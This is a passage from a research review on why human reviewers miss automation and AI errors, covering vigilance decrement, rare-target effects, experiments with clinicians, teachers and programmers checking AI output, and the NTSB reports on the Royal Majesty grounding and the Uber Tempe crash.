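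The late misses have at least two possible causes. By then people had seen a longer record of success, which should make them more complacent, but they had also been watching for longer. A night's rest before the late failure would help separate these causes, in line with the table of predictions in the previous section. For reviewers at work, the more worrying result is probably that half the people missed the failure, since a good tool's first serious mistake also comes without any earlier practice at catching one.

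### Comparison with the vigilance decrement

People miss more signals over time even when they have no automation to rely on. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people follow a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report its rare double steps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of occupational studies in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in settings including hospitals, air traffic control and lifeguarding.

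The timing resembles the flight simulation's 20 minutes, but the vigilance decrement can't explain the main result there, because people with the changing routine watched for just as long and did well. The role of other tasks also differs. Mackworth's watchers declined with a single monotonous task, while the people who had only gauges to watch caught almost everything. An off-centre pointer is easy to see, which may be why they didn't decline in the same way.

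Researchers still dispute whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued for the stricter criterion in 2016, partly because rare false reports create a floor effect. In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues answered that a 1995 analysis of 42 studies had found a large and consistent fall in sensitivity. They also objected that a shortage of false reports distorts estimates of both sensitivity and the criterion, since both come from the same model, so it cannot justify rejecting one estimate and keeping the other.

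Fraulini and colleagues prefer the theory that watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Blood flow through parts of the brain slows as a watch goes on, and it slows more when people must remember a standard than when they can compare two things in front of them. Fraulini and colleagues also criticize Thomson and colleagues for neglecting expectation. Watchers sometimes respond about as often as they think signals occur, and Fraulini and colleagues cite an argument that this comes from poor training. People who have practised with frequent signals may need time to learn that the real ones are rare.

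The objection about the shared model is fair, but the count of 42 studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If floor effects and lapses of attention can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, this can happen in many studies at once. An analysis that estimates lapses separately is more informative. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) used one in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, and found that changes in criterion and lapses again accounted for most of the decrement. Slower blood flow fits an exhausted perceptual system, but it might also accompany mind wandering.

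Still, a stricter criterion can't fully explain the results on every task. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students without an aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to find two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Two matching altitudes leave little room for doubt once someone has compared them, so even a cautious student would have had little reason to wait for more evidence. More likely, the students compared altitudes less often or less efficiently. They were no slower in the second hour to notice three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude, which anyone could see at a glance. This suggests that long sessions do the most harm to reviewers' checks that require comparison, such as checking a summary against its source.

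### Rare targets

Reliable automation makes errors rare, and rare things are easy to miss even when no automation is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a search task modelled on baggage screening, in which people looked for tools among overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Haste may explain part of this effect. People who nearly always answer "no" begin to answer faster, and sometimes press the key just before they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that with more complex baggage images, the effect persisted even when people could make corrections.

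Training doesn't remove the prevalence effect. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners. In the same year Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped real mammograms as test cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Experienced radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Of the laboratory effects in this section, the prevalence effect has the best evidence that it carries over to professionals.

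People could easily mistake the effect for complacency. If a hospital's new tool removes most of the obvious errors before a reviewer sees them, she will encounter errors less often and may catch a smaller share of them, even if her opinion of the tool doesn't change.

However, the rarity of faults doesn't explain the misses in the flight simulation. The poor steady routine left people seven faults to find every ten minutes, while the good one left them two. If rarity had caused the misses, people with the poor routine should have done clearly better, but they did not. Rarity is a more plausible part of the explanation when the automation fails only once.

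### Longer records and earlier failures

If an automated system's record of success makes people complacent, a longer record should make them more so. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, a warning light turned red and an automated aid named the cause. The students could check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, after five correct ones in a row for half of the students and 20 for the other half. Some students in each half had also seen the aid fail once at the very start.

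Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones, which was not a significant difference. Seeing the aid fail early cut the share who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. Students who had seen an early failure also checked more of the necessary readings for the rest of the two-hour session (97.4% against 92.0%). Their trust in the aid recovered slowly and never reached the level of students who had not yet seen it fail.

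The early failure fits Langer's account better than learned carelessness, in which recent experience should matter most. But 20 correct diagnoses is a much shorter record than the radiologist's 400 scans, and the experiment had too few errors to rule out a moderate effect of record length.

Reichenbach and colleagues also questioned the students straight after the wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who followed it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what they read. These four would look careful in a record of their clicks, so measuring complacency by how many documents a reviewer opens will miss such cases.

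One research design from May 2026 proposes a similar test in which 200 people would check an AI system's decisions in a simulated phishing task, after streaks of correct answers. It reports no results, so it does not yet add to the evidence that longer streaks lead to more missed errors.

### Sleep loss

The life-support simulation has also been used to study fatigue. Thirty-two engineering students each completed two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis in the second session, which was at night for half of the students. Seven of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

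The tired students checked more. At night, students opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% by day, and spent about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. But they also reported more effort and became slower at a side task, clicking on an icon. They apparently knew they were at risk of a mistake and kept up the work they thought most important.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested the effect of an early hour without a night of lost sleep. Forty-nine students ran a version of the same simulation in laboratory sessions at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The morning group checked oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken to check a correct one, while the afternoon group checked both to a similar extent. Even so, only 17% of repairs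 were correct at the aid's first failure, with no significant difference between the groups.

Fatigue did worsen performance on another set of tasks, in which the students had to notice a red light while they steered, managed fuel and listened for radio messages. When the steering was difficult, they caught 85% of the red lights in the afternoon and 64% in the early morning. Earlier participants had rated watching for the light as boring and low in priority.

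Tired students neglected dull side tasks but checked the aid at least as carefully as usual, while rested students kept up with the side tasks but were more likely to accept the aid's mistake. If professionals behave the same way, an organisation's most important misses could come from its well-rested reviewers. This evidence does not justify longer shifts, though, because a student who makes a special effort for one night may not be able to repeat it every night for a month.

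### Time pressure

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* describes two experiments in which people searched X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. They made worse decisions when they had less time. An automated aid reduced this harm only if it gave its advice after the person had assessed the image. In most cases the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone, so people must have overruled some good advice as well as correcting bad advice.

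*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller that found more benefit from time pressure. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than the aid did. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and performed as well as the aid or better.

A hurried reviewer who always follows a good aid will be right as often as the aid is, but will catch none of its errors. Following the aid therefore looks like an improvement only if the goal is overall accuracy.

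Hurry and complacency can both lead people to approve an error, but only complacent reviewers should stop checking while they still have time. A method from Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, could help distinguish the two. Participants had to uncover each X-ray image with the mouse, which recorded how much of it they had looked at before deciding. However, the students in the life-support simulation showed that people can look at something without taking it in.

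### Confidence in one's own monitoring

In a NASA experiment, Prinzel found that people who felt sure of their monitoring missed fewer failures, the opposite of what we would expect if overconfidence shortens checks. Thirty people, most of them student pilots, first did a half-hour vigilance task and filled in a questionnaire about their self-efficacy, or confidence that they could do such a task well. Prinzel split them at the median into a confident and an unconfident group. The two groups had performed about equally well, so they differed in confidence but not in measured skill.

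A week later, the participants did the three-task flight simulation with a steady or a changing routine. Prinzel scored detection with A′, a sensitivity measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The confident group averaged 0.89 and the unconfident group 0.74. If people raised almost no false alarms, these scores correspond to detection rates of about 78% and 48% under the study's formula. Only the unconfident people with the steady routine did significantly worse than the rest, so complacency seemed to affect only people who doubted themselves.

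Participants could hand the steering to the automation when the work got heavy, and 87% of the unconfident group did so, but nobody in the confident group did. Prinzel concluded that the confident group then detected fewer failures under heavy workload, but the only results the study gives by workload are ratings of how demanding the work felt. The evidence that confident participants refused help is therefore stronger than the evidence that refusing it did harm.

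These results are evidence against a simple link between confidence and careless checking, but they don't settle whether that link exists for a radiologist who only glances at a scan. People who believe they can keep up demanding monitoring may persist with it, whereas people who believe they could never overlook a bleed have a reason to stop early. The questionnaire measured something closer to persistence, and Prinzel did not ask people how many failures they thought they had caught. An experiment on overconfidence would have to ask that and compare the answers with the number they actually caught.

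### Artificial tasks and frequent failures

Frequent failures make laboratory experiments practical. If a tool is wrong on 0.5% of items, an experimenter must show each participant 4,000 items to include 20 errors, which takes more than 33 hours at 30 seconds an item. If the automation instead fails twice every ten minutes, 20 errors occur in an hour and 40 minutes.

Experiments in which the automation fails only once are more realistic, but they record only whether each participant caught that one failure. Such an experiment needs more than 90 people per group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 50% miss rate from a 30% one. Most groups in these experiments had between 15 and 25 people.

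High failure rates probably make people look more careful than they would be at work, because each failure they notice is a warning. The instructions probably do too, because participants in several of these experiments heard beforehand that the automation was imperfect and that they should check it. They also knew that the session would end the same day. None had a year's experience with the system or could have learned from colleagues which checks people usually skip.

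Other features of these experiments could make people look worse at monitoring than they are. Most participants were students with a few hours' training at most, and no lives depended on the simulated oxygen supply. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge an argument that experienced operators can partly make up for the decline in attention by using their knowledge of the situation and the procedures. A student who first saw the gauges that morning has no equivalent of a radiologist's knowledge of where bleeds are easily missed.

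The tasks also leave out much of what reviewers do. Anyone who looks at an off-centre pointer can see that it is wrong, so the gauge task mainly measures whether people look. A reviewer of a scan or a computer program must also judge whether what they see is an error. Thackray and Touchstone thought that definitive answers might require lengthy field studies in which experimenters introduce occasional errors into real or highly realistic work.

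## Experiments with doctors, teachers and programmers who review AI output

Doctors, teachers and programmers have years of professional experience, which should make them better at catching a machine's errors than the students in most laboratory experiments. Since 2023, several research teams have tested this by giving professionals AI output, or material they believed was AI output, containing deliberate mistakes. Participants had to judge whether an answer was right, not just notice an off-centre pointer.

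Most of these participants worked at their own pace. The researchers did not control how much participants had slept or how long they had already worked that day, so it is only an assumption that they were rested.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the earlier experiments, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They graded each one in BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

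| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Their figure is rough because it comes from only 60 readings, 12 by each of five radiologists.

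The falls in accuracy probably overstate the harm, because the baseline is accuracy on mammograms with correct suggestions, and those suggestions may have helped the radiologists reach 80%. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60.

These radiologists were experts or becoming experts, and they set their own pace. The results show that they deferred to the supposed AI, but not whether they studied the images first. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), they spent less time on each mammogram as the experiment went on. They may have learned the display, or they may have begun to skim. Skimming would clearly have been complacent, because 30% of the later suggestions were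 wrong.

Eye movements can help to separate complacency from deference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This looks more like complacency than deference, because a reader who studies a suspicious spot and then defers to the AI has at least looked at it. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a radiologist who fails to notice a cancer won't look at it for long, whatever she thinks of the AI.

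Experts seem to cope better when the AI's mistake is a false alarm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

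This experiment measures the harm more directly than the mammography experiment does because it included readings without AI. In both experiments, false alarms swayed inexperienced readers the most. In the mammography experiment, these readers were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. Foroughi and colleagues also found that people overlooked an automated system's misses more often than its false alarms. An expert can recognize that a marked spot is a harmless fork in an artery, but her knowledge can't help her judge a cancer she hasn't noticed.

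### Teachers with an answer key

A radiologist may accept a wrong suggestion because the image is hard to read. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ruled out difficulty as an explanation by giving reviewers the answers. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in a subject they taught, already graded 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the exercise deserved an 8 and the grade was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2 and the grade was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade.

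Each teacher then gave the exercise their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

When the original grade was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the error by 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the original grade was too lenient, teachers were off by 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, which was not a significant difference.

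The AI label therefore accounts for only a small part of the error that teachers left in place. Even with the answer key in front of them and the belief that a colleague had given the grade, they were still off by an average of nearly half the original error when the grade was harsh and nearly two-thirds when it was lenient. Some may have wanted to give credit for effort, but many were probably influenced by seeing a grade already on the page.

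It isn't clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh grades. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's own account of the research. The data support this explanation only weakly. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both cases, though the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

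The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves as good with technology. In each case, it had no clear effect on teachers in the opposite group. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because the uncertainty ranges for some of the groups overlap. With that caveat, the results might suggest that confidence with technology makes people worse reviewers.

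The teachers were experts, with an average of 20 years' experience, and were under no time pressure. They may not have been trying very hard, since the median teacher finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. But low effort or tiredness can't explain the difference between the labels, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. A long record of success by the AI can't explain it either, because each teacher saw only one grade from the supposed AI. The result is good evidence of a small amount of deference to a machine, but it doesn't show how complacency develops.

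### Physicians who could learn from results

Reviewers at work rarely know the correct answer, but they may see what happens after they follow a system's advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would use such results to correct an AI's mistake. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

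The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug helped both groups equally. In the second, patients in both groups recovered just as often without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: drug works equally for all | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
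|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

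In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the AI's classification look accurate. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 19 out of 30 compared with 14 out of 30 in the other group. A physician who looked only at recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare only the patients who had taken the drug, because they recovered equally often in both groups.

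Even then, she might not have had enough evidence. A typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. With so few patients, chance alone could easily make the two recovery rates differ by up to 28 percentage points. Her own results therefore could not rule out a real difference of 18.5 points, the average difference that physicians reported. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the AI may have been a reasonable response to an unfamiliar disease, and some reliance does seem defensible given these figures.

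The physicians' belief in the useless drug is harder to defend. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and most of those patients recovered anyway. But the physicians may have misunderstood what they were rating. Their average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered without considering how many would have recovered anyway, a mistake people also make without AI.

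These participants described themselves as physicians and had more than ten years' experience on average, and the procedure did not rush them. Their expertise was of limited use because the disease was invented and they had no clinical experience of it. They deferred to the classification, but perhaps not because it came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025 without attributing the classification to an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its classification significantly more. Like the teachers, the physicians may have accepted a judgment largely because they saw it before making their own.

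### Programmers who were sure of faulty code

The experiments so far show people accepting wrong answers, but not how sure they were that they had checked well enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this confidence in 36 programmers who worked with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Each programmer completed six short programming tasks in Python, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an obvious failure and one with a silent defect.

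Automatic checks reported the obvious failure, but the program with the silent defect passed. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They moved on once the program passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

In one task, the agent wrote a program to add up gym members' charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the mistake. A better test was to charge a member and then refund the same amount, which should bring the total to zero.

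Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks that had usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This is clear evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that overconfidence caused the failures. Participants rated their confidence at the end of each task, so a check that found nothing may have made them confident. They were also almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, with first-round averages of 4.12 for failures and 4.30 for successes. Their confidence didn't follow the difficulty of the task either. Only one participant in 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, while nine in 12 fixed the billing program, yet average confidence was above 4 for both.

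Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded what participants did, which makes it possible to see where the 43 failed checks went wrong.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied only on the required automatic checks | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the program | 5 |
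| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The 29 failures in the first two rows look most like complacency. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three, which warranted more than a general check. But in 23 of the 29, the participant did some extra checking, so a manager who asked only whether reviewers had tested the code would have been satisfied. The other 14 failures look more like a lack of skill, because the participant checked for specific problems but chose the wrong one, misread the result or could not repair the code.

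Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Regular use of AI agents made no difference to how many defects people fixed.

The agent had no long record of success that could have made participants complacent. They seem to have trusted the automatic checks, and one reported assuming that the solution was correct once the tests passed. Complacency from repeated success did come up in interviews the researchers had held beforehand with 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing the task over once it was clearly doing well. Another knew that accepting output unchecked was bad practice and said the problem was discipline rather than awareness.

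Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time probably helped them find defects, but they must have spent some of it repairing what they found. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the successful tasks (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes might therefore underrate the careful ones.

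### Improvement between rounds

Fatigue was probably not the main cause of the failures, because participants did better as the session went on. They resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards.

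Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognized the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31% in the first. Feedback or practice could have caused this improvement and hidden some tiredness. The result is therefore evidence against fatigue as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that nobody was tired. Time pressure is also an unlikely explanation, since participants decided when they had finished.

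Participants checked better after seeing their results, but they didn't learn how often they still missed defects. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they completed one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may undo the effect of a failure.

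That would be a serious problem for training that relies on planned exposure to failures, but the evidence is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants also resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the extra alertness it caused had worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Part of the drop is probably due to chance or to those six people being weaker programmers.

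### Feeling thorough and feeling sure

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they were right than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average for silent-defect tasks they got right and 3.49 for those they got wrong. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect.

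The difference probably arises because programmers use different evidence to answer the two questions. A programmer can remember whether she ran a test or read the code line by line, but not a defect she never noticed. She therefore has to base her confidence on signs that the program works, and a silent defect doesn't change those signs. If the program passes the automatic checks, she can feel sure of it even though she has hardly examined it.

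Reviewers can also gain confidence directly from the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes they kept their original category but changed how confident they were in it, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A resident could therefore become more certain without seeing anything new in the image.

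Feeling thorough is still only a rough guide to how thoroughly someone checked. Participants tended to feel more thorough on tasks where they spent longer or ran the code more often than usual, but the correlations were weak (0.26 and 0.16). They also gave the rating at the end of the task, when catching a defect might have made them feel thorough. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because someone who usually gave herself a 5 did not necessarily check more than someone who usually gave himself a 3. An organization could therefore use low ratings to help choose which of a reviewer's items need a second look, but not to identify its best reviewers.

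### Experience with AI

The programmers who regularly used agents were no better at finding defects, and the teachers who felt confident with technology seemed to defer more, which suggests that inexperience with AI is not the main problem. Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence for harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

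In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. In their theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject overestimate their understanding.

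An experiment tested the theory on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% among people with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most.

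The curve fits the theory, but it measures how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. Changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible, so a peak in switching isn't necessarily a peak in automation bias. Participants also had good reason to want advice, since in practice rounds with no time limit they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows how willing amateurs are to defer when they are hurried and unsure. It is weak evidence about unhurried experts, and it can't show complacency, because nobody had time to develop a habit of skipping checks.

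Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring automation bias. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. This time they counted how often people changed their answer to match wrong AI advice on the easier aircraft, where a careful look could reveal the right answer. Cadets did so in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

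The cadets knew more about AI, but that may not be why they followed wrong advice less often than the public. In the same analysis, experience and knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. Practice scores did not significantly predict this either, although the cadets were better at identifying aircraft, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The cadets may have followed wrong advice less often because of their military training, the kind of person who goes to West Point, or the three years between the two surveys.

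Both groups had the same few seconds, so time pressure is not a good explanation for the gap. But both groups were rushed, and the cadets were future officers with no special expertise in recognizing aircraft. The comparison shows that some people defer to a machine much less than others under the same conditions, but not which part of the cadets' background made the difference.

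## Evidence from workplaces and accident investigations

Accident reports and usage records can show what happens to people who have worked with an automated system for months, which an experiment lasting a few hours can't. But nobody assigns these workers to conditions at random, and several causes often act at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has described two accidents in enough detail to separate some of those causes.

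### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the problem began the day before, when the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after it left Bermuda.

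Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading. The autopilot couldn't detect the change and steered by these estimates for about 34 hours while wind and current pushed the ship west.

The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters to show that it had no valid satellite position. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The officers all testified that they had not noticed the letters, although they knew what the abbreviations meant and read coordinates off the same small screen every hour to plot the ship's position.

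Those hourly plots only copied the GPS error onto a paper chart, although they looked like checks. An automatic alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's estimate. Both positions now relied on the same speed and compass data, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

The ship had a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land and still worked. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing its positions with the GPS positions. The chief officer testified that he had compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the day of the grounding and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's path, because a steady drift would have put the GPS position about 14 miles off by then.

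The officers had several more chances to notice the error that evening.

| Time | What the officers could have noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:45 p.m. | A radar target appeared where and when the chief officer expected the first buoy of the shipping lane | He took it for that buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away |
| From 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
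| About 9:45 p.m. | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| After 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
| 10:25 p.m. | | The ship ran aground |

The depth alarm could also have warned them, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at zero, its harbor setting.

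For most of the voyage, the officers' behavior looks like complacency, because they had an independent way to check the GPS and did not use it properly. The last two hours look more like automation bias. The second officer had evidence that the ship was off course, but he gave more weight to the electronic map. He testified that he had reported seeing the buoy, though he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it.

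The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before this one. The sea was calm and the weather clear, and nothing suggests he was short of time. The autopilot's manual contained a warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

The NTSB attributed the grounding partly to the officers' "overreliance" on automation. It suggested that they may have stopped seeing a need for two sources of position because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. That doesn't explain the second officer's behavior well, because he had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had never worked with such a system before. He may have picked up his habits from colleagues, an influence that laboratory experiments leave out.

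Poor training and design also contributed. The officers had learned the system on the job, with no formal course or test. They had also seen "SOL" and "DR" during earlier signal problems, which usually lasted a few minutes and also set off the position alarm. They may have learned from this to ignore the letters and wait for the alarm. The NTSB compared this to a pattern Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry described in 1980, in which people come to use a backup warning as their main source of information.

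### The test-vehicle death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

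*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the operator looked down about six seconds before the impact. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent.

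Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash. Uber relied on the operator to act. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

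The evidence of poor monitoring is stronger for this crash than for the ship, where it comes largely from testimony. A camera recorded where the operator was looking, so investigators did not have to infer her inattention from the crash. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel a third of a mile.

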